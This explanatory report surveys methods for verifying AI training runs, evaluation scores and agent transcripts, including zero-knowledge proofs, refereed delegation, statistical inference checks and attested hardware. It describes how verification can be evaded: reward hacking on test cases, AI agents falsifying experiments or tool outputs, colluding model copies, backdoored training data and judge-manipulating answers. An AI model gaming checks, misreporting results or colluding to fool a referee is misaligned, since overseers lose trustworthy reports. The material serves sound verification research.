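Suppose the auditor selects one number in the output of a matrix multiplication. The developer gives the zkVM the row and column that produced it, along with their Merkle paths. The zkVM checks the paths, repeats the multiplications and additions for that number, and looks up the activation function's value in a table with 65,536 entries. If one server sent the result to another, the zkVM also checks that the same value appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed. The auditor sees the hashes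 and the proof, but none of the weights or data.

The zkVM in this design checks the floating-point results that the GPUs produced, whereas the other systems in this section prove an integer version of the model. Special circuits split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and enforce the rounding rules, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. Freivalds' check doesn't work with floating-point results, because A(B*r*) and C*r* round at different points and can differ even when the GPU computed C correctly.

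The design therefore goes back to sampling, checking 4,605 random entries in a typical matrix. A developer that falsified 1% of the entries would escape detection with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. One that falsified 0.1% would escape about 1% of the time, and a single false entry would almost always go undetected unless another check caught it.

### Why the estimated cost is so low

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. They assume a training budget of $100 million:

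| Source of cost | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate |
| Proving the parts the auditor selects | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

They contrast this with an earlier estimate from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times. Most of the difference is because the new design proves much less. Proving one complete step with it would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, and each proof would still check only a sample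 of the matrix entries. Checking every entry would multiply the cost by roughly another 100,000. The 0.33% figure covers proofs of ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller checks, most of them of a single operation.

Limits on total computation are easier to enforce than compliance with every detail. The developer commits to a maximum, and each step's proof adds to a running total. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared data would need uncommitted examples in half the steps, so seven random checks would expose this 99% of the time. Extra steps would also produce extra network traffic, which the taps count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

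All of this is a projection, since nobody has built the system. The estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Kaizen and VeriLoRA did this in integer arithmetic, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet done it in real floating-point arithmetic, even for a transformer with a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

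Repeatability could also slow training more than the table shows. The measurements cover one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Another common method splits each layer across the GPUs in a server, and its available repeatable settings cut the speed of some transfers by 64 to 89%. Hardware faults also cause problems, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse for a deliberate change.

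The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres. The taps also miss traffic between GPUs in the same server. These gaps are serious because many leading models use a mixture of experts and extensive reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to cover each of these without changing the basic design.

Another proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also combines network taps with random samples from committed records, but its first option for checking the samples is to rerun them on isolated machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are its second option, "if and when they mature".

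### Proving rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model gives each answer a score called a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can't commit to the training data in advance, because the model produces it during the run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch how to extend their design to this case. The developer commits to the random seeds used to generate the answers, so that the current weights and the seed determine each answer. A proof can then show that the model generated it. If a fixed rule sets the reward, such as whether code passes its tests, the rule goes into the specification and the proof covers its result. If a trained model sets the reward, that model needs its own commitment and proof of training. They suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where fixed rules are common.

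Proving even the answers would take a lot of computation. At Sable's speed for a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 1,000 answers of about 4,000 tokens each would take 26 GPU-hours and cost about $64. A single update may use that many answers, and proving the update itself would add to the total.

Such proofs would stop a developer from inventing rewards or attributing a person's answers to the model. They wouldn't show that the rewards measure the right thing. A model could learn to cheat by writing programs that recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs. The proof would still be valid, because the programs pass the tests and the rewards are computed correctly.

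### What a proved run can hide

A proof of one run doesn't show how many others there were. Suppose a new training method makes no difference, but has a 5% chance of looking significantly better in any one experiment. A laboratory that runs 20 experiments has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result, and it can publish that run with a valid proof. To rule this out, readers would need the laboratory to register every run before seeing the results, and they would need some assurance that it had no unregistered runs.

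International agreements face the same problem on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared computing clusters as a separate task from checking declared ones. The first task calls for methods such as inspecting chips, studying satellite images and protecting whistleblowers.

The commitment fixes the initial weights but doesn't show that they were random. A developer could therefore train a model in secret, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, and declare only the computation that follows. Deriving the initial weights from a public random number would prevent this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list several details a protocol would still need to settle, such as how to round the numbers.

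A developer can also honestly commit to bad data. If someone has planted examples that teach a model to insert a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears, the proof will confirm that the developer trained on those examples. Keeping the dataset secret makes them harder for outsiders to find. The design can run a public classifier on random examples inside the proof and limit the share that it flags, but this helps only if the classifier recognizes the planted examples.

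Finally, the design's random sampling can miss a falsified step. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps and the developer has falsified only one, the sample misses it 99% of the time. One step could be enough to replace the model with weights from an undeclared run, and every later step would then be correct because it would start from the replacement. A chain of complete proofs for every step would prevent this, but for training that updates all of a model's weights, the systems described here have produced such chains only for networks with around 10 million parameters.

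## Can an evaluation score be proved?

To produce an evaluation score, a developer runs a model separately on many test questions, a program marks the answers, and a formula turns the marks into one number. A proof of the score combines proofs of all those runs with a proof of the marking, and its specification has to fix every choice that affects the result.

### What the developer must commit to

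Suppose a developer claims that its model scored 82.4% on a test with 1,000 questions. Each item in the table needs a commitment, because the developer could exploit any item without one.

| Item | What the developer could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Weights | Use a stronger model for the hard questions |
| Test questions and correct answers | Drop questions the model got wrong, or change the answer key |
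| Prompts | Add hints to the instructions around each question |
| Sampling settings and random numbers | Generate answers until one is right |
| Scoring program | Accept looser answers |
| Rule for combining results | Pick the most flattering average |

The scoring program and the combining rule are easy to overlook. One scoring program for multiple-choice questions might look for a letter at the start of the reply, while another compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. If the model's most likely first word is "The", the first program marks the answer wrong, but the second may still mark it right. The combining rule can also change the score. Suppose a test has 900 history questions and 100 physics questions, and the model gets 90% of the history and 50% of the physics right. Its score is 86% if every question counts equally and 70% if every subject counts equally.

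The proofs must also cover the whole test, or a developer could assemble 1,000 valid proofs by repeating easy questions. With a Merkle tree over the questions, each proof can include its question's position, and readers can check that every position occurs exactly once.

### The first general scheme

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that could prove scores for many kinds of model. It works like this:

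1. The developer converts the model to ONNX, a standard file format for machine learning models, and a toolkit called ezkl turns it into a circuit. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer chooses a test set, runs the model on it in the ordinary way, and saves every input and output.
3. For each saved pair, the developer proves that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives that output for that input. The weights stay secret.
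4. The developer packages the proofs and publishes them with the hash.
5. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can demand a proof for it and compare the hash with the published one.

The customer's challenge guards against what South and colleagues call a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker's emissions scandal. In this scenario, a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety in a way that reduces its performance, publishes the safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning.

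How the developer packages the proofs determines what else readers can learn. If it publishes all the outputs, anyone can calculate other statistics from them. For example, a face recognition model that is right for 95% of a group of 900 people and 45% of a group of 100 scores 90% overall, and readers need the individual outputs to discover the gap. But competitors could use those outputs to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead use another circuit that checks all the proofs and reveals only the score. This keeps the outputs private, but readers can't look for such gaps, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score.

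| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 715 kB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model took the longest to prove, even though the image generator has four times as many parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations and the language model performs more of them. It also needed a separate proof for every token. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days, and the model is far too small to be useful.

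### A thousand multiple-choice questions

FlashProve has since brought such a test down to a few hours, for a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters. Suppose each question fills the system's window of 1,024 tokens and the answer is a single letter. FlashProve certifies one token per proof by default, so one proof covers one answer. At the rates that Pogorelec lists, the whole test requires:

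- **Proving:** 1,000 × 1,024 tokens at 110 tokens per second, which takes about 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 GPU-hours.
- **Downloading:** 1,000 × 18.78 MB, or about 19 GB.
- **Checking:** 1,000 × 17 seconds, or 4.7 hours on 24 CPU threads.

The checking could be much faster. A single thread takes 21 seconds per proof, so 24 threads checking different proofs could finish in about 15 minutes if they don't slow each other down.

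The figure of 2.6 GPU-hours applies if the prover works in batches. Proving the answers one at a time would take 16 GPU-hours at the speed given in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report on the system.

Running the test without proofs would take about two minutes of GPU time. If the weights are public, a reader with suitable hardware can repeat it, so proofs of scores are mainly useful for secret models. The proved score is for the integer version of the model, which sometimes gives different answers from the version customers normally use. The proof shows only which token ranked first, so it doesn't support a scoring program that compares the probabilities of the four letters.

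Readers who can tolerate a small error don't need all 1,000 proofs. The developer can commit to every answer, and the reader then picks 100 at random and asks for proofs of those. Generating them takes about 16 minutes of GPU time. To raise the score by three points, the developer would have to falsify 30 answers, and the sample would miss all of them only 4% of the time. Random checks work much better here than on a long computation, where one false step can change the whole result, because one false answer changes this score by only a tenth of a point.

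### Twenty valid runs, one published

A developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose a model would get 82.4% of the questions in a very large pool right, and each run of the test uses 1,000 questions drawn at random. The score then varies from run to run, with a standard error of

√(0.824 × 0.176 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. About two thirds of runs will score between 81.2% and 83.6%. A developer that runs the test many times and publishes only the best result will usually report a score that is too high:

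| Number of runs | Average excess of the best score over the true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points |

If the developer ran the test 20 times and published the best score, that score would be 84.6% on average. Its proof would be valid, and a competitor with an equally good model that ran the test once would seem to be two points behind. Selecting the best run takes very little extra time, because the developer can do all 20 runs without proofs, at two minutes each, and prove only the best one.

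Besides varying the question set, a developer can try different prompts, sampling settings, scoring programs and versions of the model, and any of these may produce a high score by luck.

### Committing to the plan in advance

To fix this, the developer can publish a commitment to the whole plan before the first run, including the number of runs and how it will combine them. If the plan calls for the average of 20 runs, the extra runs make the result more accurate, reducing the standard error to about 0.27 points. The developer also enters each run in a public log before starting it, so readers can see if a run has no result and the developer can't drop bad runs unnoticed.

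This fails if the developer can hide runs. For example, a test might have fixed, public questions, and the model might always choose its most likely token, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The developer privately tries 20 prompts and finds one that happens to score 84.6%. It then commits to that prompt and does the official run, which gives 84.6% again, and the log contains one plan and one run, in the right order.

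Fresh questions would prevent this. If the test questions are chosen using a public random number that appears only after the commitment, a prompt that was merely lucky in private has no advantage in the official run. Private trials are then mostly harmless and may help the developer find a prompt that really is better.

However, the developer could still enter 20 plans under different names and reveal only the best one. A commitment hides its contents, so outsiders can't tell that all 20 concern the same model. Preventing this requires a safeguard outside the proof system, either a registry that identifies who is behind each entry and publishes the abandoned ones, or an independent evaluator that holds the questions and gives each developer one attempt.

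Claims that a search found nothing have a similar gap. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove, before releasing code, that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it without finding one. If these are all output tokens, proving them at FlashProve's rate of about 39 per second would take about seven GPU-hours. But the developer could leave out an attempt that did find a vulnerability, because the proof can't show that no other search took place.

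### Leaked questions and model judges

A developer can also train a model on the test. South and colleagues point out that such a model would pass every check, even if the developer served the same model to customers. Suppose the model from the earlier example has memorized the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions and still gets 82.4% of the other 800 right. It will score 85.9%, and the proof will confirm that score.

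As in zkLLMPoT, the developer can commit to the weights before it sees the questions. But it has to see the questions to run the model, so they are no longer secret when it commits to its next model. Evaluators therefore need new questions each time, or a setup such as attested hardware that lets the model answer without the developer seeing the questions.

South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark private and publish only its hash. Readers could then confirm that two models took the same test, although a score on a test they can't see means little by itself. The hash also can't show who has seen the questions, and it would remain valid even if an employee leaked them to one developer.

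Many tests ask for essays, explanations or research papers and use a second model, the grader, to score them. The specification must then include the grader's weights, prompt and settings, and the prover must also prove the grader's runs. If another company owns the grader and keeps its weights secret, that company has to produce those proofs.

Even then, the proof shows only that the judge gave a certain mark. In the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the new judge passed twice as many papers as the original, and valid proofs could have accompanied both results. A developer that tried both judges could publish the higher figure, so the plan has to name the judge in advance. Even with a named judge, an answer may contain text that causes the judge to give it a higher mark.

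### Proving what an agent did

Scores on tests of AI agents are harder to prove because an agent does more than generate text. It might read a file, write a program, run it, and use the result to decide what to do next. A provider could run the right model and still make up the tool outputs, for example by inserting "all tests passed" into the transcript. The model would then continue as if this were true.

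Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, designed a system that covers both parts. It proves the whole process that turns the input tokens into output tokens, and connects each tool result to a separate proof of where it came from. If the tool is a program, a zkVM proves that it ran and gave that result. If the result came from a website, a technique called zkTLS proves that the site's server sent it over an encrypted connection. (The server may still have sent false information.)

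Like Sable, the system proves the entire text in one pass, and here the text includes all the agent's steps. If the scale used to convert values to whole numbers depended on the input, a later token could change how the system rounded earlier values, and the single pass might not match what the model computed at the time. Wang and colleagues therefore set the scale from the weights alone and designed the scheme so that an honest transcript never fails because of the conversion.

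| Test | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcript of 512 tokens | 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| A coding assistant's run | 99.74 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report that, for the GPT-2 transcript, proving was 767 times as fast as with zkGPT, and checking took 0.42 seconds instead of 73 minutes. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and agents that work for hours can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even at the same speed per token, a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take 11 hours to prove, and attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer.

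A system like this would rule out invented runs by the research agents described at the start, but an agent could still make 20 attempts and submit only the transcript of the best one.

### Proofs about data the verifier has barely seen

A score measures how a model did on the questions in a test, but readers usually want to know how it will do on other questions of the same kind. In statistical terms, they care about its performance on a distribution, a source that produces each possible question with some probability. Nobody can commit to a distribution they know only through samples, so the verifier has to draw some samples itself. Theorists study how far an untrusted prover can reduce the number of samples the verifier needs.

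For a fixed model, a verifier needs no help with the statistics. To estimate the model's accuracy to within *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to test

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

random questions. For an error of at most three percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 2,050 questions, regardless of the model's size or the number of possible questions. For one point it is about 18,400. The developer still has to prove that the committed model gave the answers.

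Detecting rare failures takes far more samples. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.3% of prompts, 1,000 random prompts will all get safe answers about 5% of the time. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a verifier would need about three million random prompts without a failure.

Some claims also involve models that nobody has tested. If a company says that no model of a certain kind would do noticeably better than its own, measuring the accuracy of the company's model can't settle the claim. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) introduced a way to study such claims, called **PAC verification**, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Its goal, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains, was to let a verifier check an untrusted learner's result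 without repeating the learning.

Let *F* be a class of possible models. The prover offers a model *h* and claims that

error(*h*) ≤ (lowest error of any model in *F*) + *ε*.

The verifier should accept such a model with high probability if the prover is honest, and a dishonest prover should have only a small chance of getting a worse model accepted. The definition in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) counts the prover's and verifier's samples separately because the verifier is meant to need fewer. It also distinguishes protocols that work for every distribution from those that assume the verifier knows how the inputs are distributed but not their correct answers.

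How much the prover helps depends on the class of rules being learned. For rules that answer "yes" when a number falls in any of up to *d* separate ranges, learning the best rule takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but a protocol by Mutreja and Shafer lets a verifier check it with roughly √*d*. For 10,000 ranges, that means about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors and the required precision. Goldwasser and her three co-authors also found a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea from learned models to more general statistical algorithms.

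Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum studied claims about the distribution itself. For example, a company might make a claim about how evenly its users' requests are spread over *N* possible types. Estimating this from samples alone takes almost *N* samples. In *Verifying the Unseen* (2022), they showed that a verifier working with a prover who knows the distribution needs only about √*N* samples, or roughly 1,000 for a million types, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In 2024 they extended this to any property that a computer could check in polynomial time given a full description of the distribution. The newer protocol takes four messages and is an argument, because it relies on hash functions.

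Their verifier can't work with far fewer samples, as an example with repeated items shows. Suppose a source contains either a million equally likely items or half a million. In 3,000 draws, the verifier should see about 4.5 repeats in the first case and 9 in the second. In 100 draws, it will almost certainly see none in either case, so it can't catch a prover that lies about the source's size.

All these protocols require the verifier to have its own access to the distribution. A regulator that wants to check a claim about a company's users needs a random sample of their real requests. If the company chooses the sample, it can leave out the requests that its model handles badly, and the regulator will reach an accurate conclusion about the wrong distribution.

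## When are cheaper checks enough?

Producing a proof with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing the answer it covers. A sceptic who has the weights and a suitable machine could instead rerun the job, which takes about as long as the original run. If the two outputs match exactly, no further check is needed. If they differ, the provider may have cheated, or the two machines may have rounded differently.

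### Why two honest runs can disagree

Rounding makes the order of floating-point additions matter, sometimes a great deal. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line the 0.1 disappears, because 10²⁰ + 0.1 has 22 digits and the standard 64-bit format keeps about 16.

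A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each entry of a matrix product, and it divides the work among its processors. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the division depends on the other requests the GPU is handling. With one request, it may compute *a* + *b* on one processor and *c* + *d* on another, then add the results. With four requests, it may give each processor whole rows, so the same sum becomes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Another type of GPU may use yet another order. The results usually differ only in their last bits, but that can be enough to change a model's reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and gave 80 different replies.

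The remedy is to fix the order of every addition. Thinking Machines wrote kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation) that use the same order however many requests arrive. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical replies in 1,000 runs. Fixing the order slows the GPU because the fastest order varies with the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput loss of about 61.5% with the original version and 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved it. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer also slowed the ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%.

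These losses can be reduced. CoRun keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size, so the GPU always computes in the same order. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with fixed-order kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more latency, on one generation of Nvidia GPUs with a fixed set of software. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2%.

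Fixing the kernels may not be enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results can also change the output (*Vosti*, 2026). CoRun's guarantee applies only if both runs use the same hardware, software and number of GPUs, so an auditor with different machines needs a stronger guarantee.

### Two parties and a referee

When honest runs always match, a weak verifier can settle a dispute between two strong machines. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes **refereed delegation**, in which a client gives the same job to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

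Take the program from the start of this report that adds up a million numbers. Alice runs it correctly. Bob adds an extra 500 at step 700,000, so their totals differ. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the program's state, here just the running total, at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the disagreement starts later, and if they differ, it has already started. The referee then does the same with the half that remains:

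| Round | Compare the state after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Match | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Match | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Match | 687,501 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | Differ | 687,501 to 718,750 |

Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, it takes at most 20 rounds to narrow the dispute to a single step. Alice and Bob agree on the total before step 700,000 but disagree on the total after it. The referee does that one addition and sees that Bob is wrong.

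Bob can't avoid detection by lying about the earlier hashes, because the search always ends at a step where he and Alice agree about the state before it but disagree about the state after it, and Alice's version is correct. Random replay had to repeat 950,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding this fault. The referee finds it every time by repeating one step, but someone has to run the whole computation a second time.

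### Verde

The state of a neural network in training can fill many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so hashing it after every step would be very slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to avoid this. The trainers save only occasional checkpoints. If there is a dispute, they re-run the steps between the last checkpoint they agree on and the next one, saving more checkpoints this time, and repeat the process in rounds. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds can find the disputed step among a million, and each trainer repeats only about 1% of the job. Storing the checkpoints takes a few terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 20 per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but each trainer repeats more than 5% of the job.

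A single training step is still too much work for a weak referee. The trainers therefore hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix product, in the disputed step, and the referee finds the first operation where their hashes differ. Sometimes the referee can decide without computing anything, because one trainer used the wrong operation or an input that doesn't match the checkpoint. Otherwise the referee runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources the whole model needs.

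Verde includes a library, RepOps, that makes different types of GPU add numbers in the same order. On an A100, RepOps increased inference time by 58% and training time by 67% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, inference took 98% longer and LoRA fine-tuning took 126% longer. On an older T4 GPU, training the smaller model took 374% longer. Two parties that run the larger model with RepOps therefore use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run, far less than FlashProve needs. But RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit formats most developers use. Each run also has to fit on one GPU, so RepOps can't yet handle the largest models.

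*TAO* (2025) does not use fixed-order kernels. Its referee accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operation. This works on ordinary GPUs, but the tolerance also lets a dishonest party introduce a small error at every operation.

### If both parties are copies of one AI

Refereed delegation fails if neither party is honest. If both report the same false output, they have no dispute for the referee to check. If they report different false outputs, the referee exposes one party but accepts the other's output. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by renting the same data centre.

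Two copies of one AI system look like a poor choice by this standard, because a prompt or a hidden flaw in training that leads one copy to cheat may well lead the other to cheat too. Their false outputs would also be more likely to match. Two unrelated systems that cheated would be very unlikely to produce identical false outputs by accident, but two copies could do so without communicating if both trained for 320 epochs instead of 400 to save time and used the declared random seed.

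The specification already fixes the program, the data and the seeds, so a university or a rival company could do the second run with ordinary software, without an AI agent. Either could also repeat only a random sample of jobs, provided the original agent can't tell in advance which ones.

### Proof-of-Learning

In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, which was meant to verify training without a second full run. The trainer saves checkpoints and gives them to the verifier, along with the data used between them. The verifier re-runs only the stretches where the weights changed most. They reasoned that honest training changes the weights gradually, so anyone who faked a model's training history would have to include a suspicious jump.

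A forger who knows this rule can work around it. Someone who has stolen a model and wants to claim to have trained it could invent a path from random weights to the stolen ones in thousands of tiny steps, then mix in a few genuine training steps with larger changes. The verifier would re-run the genuine steps and find nothing wrong. Rounding also makes honest runs differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies, and a fake update smaller than the tolerance may pass even if it has nothing to do with the data.

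In 2023, Fang, Jia and colleagues demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. All seven inventors of the method co-wrote the paper. Arun and colleagues conclude that such methods are perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks.

### Statistical checks on a model's answers

Other methods allow for differences between honest runs and test whether a discrepancy is larger than rounding could cause. The verifier needs the weights and a GPU, but it can process a finished reply in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

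*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's last layer every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token. The fingerprint holds the 128 largest, which rounding affects least. The verifier recomputes the numbers and counts how many have a different exponent (the power of two that sets a number's size). Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128. Secretly changing the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, and further limits on differences in the remaining digits, TOPLOC caught every changed model, prompt and number format in these tests and raised no false alarms.

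However, the fingerprint shows only that the recorded numbers match the text. A provider can have a cheaper model write the reply, run the advertised model over it once, and submit a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues note that this works for any text, so even a reply typed by a person would pass.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, also checks how the provider chose each token. Many language models choose by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in honest runs more than 98% of tokens matched. When they don't match, the verifier checks how far the reported token's total falls below the highest total. Suppose the verifier gets totals of 5.20 for "yes", 5.19 for "no" and 2.20 for "perhaps". A provider that reported "no" may have rounded differently,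 but rounding is very unlikely to explain "perhaps".

By averaging these gaps over many tokens, the verifier could tell 4-bit models from the 16-bit originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory with 8-bit numbers. A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit models, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

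A careful provider can still cheat without being caught. If customers test only with randomness switched off, which avoids the need for a shared seed, the provider can run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. It can also change tokens only where two choices are nearly tied. Because the verifier averages over thousands of tokens, it may miss a single altered reply. When the verifier allowed for several types of GPU, the basic test also missed some small changes to one of the models, including a slightly higher sampling temperature (more random choices).

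### Sampled traces

TOPLOC and DiFR require a verifier that can run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that removes this requirement. The provider commits to the weights in advance and, for each answer, to every intermediate value in the network. The verifier picks a value at random in the output layer and checks that it follows from the weights and the values in the layer below. It then picks one of those values, checks it in the same way, and continues down to the input. Checking unconnected values at random works less well, because two models may compute nearly the same values in their early layers.

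Committing to the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checked the result in about 12 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. The faster method's proof is larger, at 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights.

Every path the team tested could distinguish the chat version of Llama-2-7B from its base model. The team also tried to forge intermediate values for the chat model by numerical optimisation, but no forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. These results cover a provider that swaps models and some fairly natural forgeries.

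A cheat who understands the protocol is much harder to catch. Suppose they compute everything honestly except for one of the 4,096 values in a layer, then carry the change through to the output. A random path includes that value with probability 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths to catch the change 95% of the time. Sending those paths separately would take about 42 GB, three times the size of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

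They argue that a weak check can still be useful when a provider answers many requests or faces a heavy penalty if caught. That seems right for a company that secretly serves a cheaper model. It has to cheat often to save much money, so even a 1% chance of detection per false answer would give a 95% chance of catching it within 300 false answers. But an AI agent that wants to falsify one experiment may need to cheat only once.

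### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they loaded. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, and the chip runs the program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash, producing an **attestation**. The reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the expected program. The overhead is small because the chip runs the program normally. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead of less than 7% for most typical language model requests.

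*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to evaluations in which the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret. Both load their data into the protected area, which runs the test and releases the result with an attestation. The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them. The paper's prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

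All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret, and in October 2025 researchers published several attacks that needed only cheap equipment and physical access. Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems by watching the encrypted traffic to memory. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same coded value, which gave the attackers patterns to exploit. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a statement that a program ran under protection when it ran on an unprotected machine or never ran at all. TEE.fail also showed how to undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

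Intel and AMD say these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. But an AI company under audit often owns the machines, so attestation is more convincing when someone else holds the hardware.

The table compares these methods with a full proof.

| Method | Overhead | Main assumption | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | A second run, plus a slowdown of about 2% to nearly fourfold | The verifier has the weights, the data and compatible machines | Any difference in the output shows |
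| Verde | About four times one ordinary run for an 8-billion-parameter model | At least one party is honest | The correct output, even if only one step was false |
| Proof-of-Learning | Stored checkpoints and a partial re-run | Nobody can forge a gradual training history, which is false | None against known attacks |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus one pass by the verifier | The provider really used the model to choose the tokens | Statistical evidence that the text and the recorded values fit the model |
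| Token-DiFR | Almost none for the provider, plus one pass by the verifier | Both sides share a seed and a sampling method | Statistical evidence about a batch of replies |
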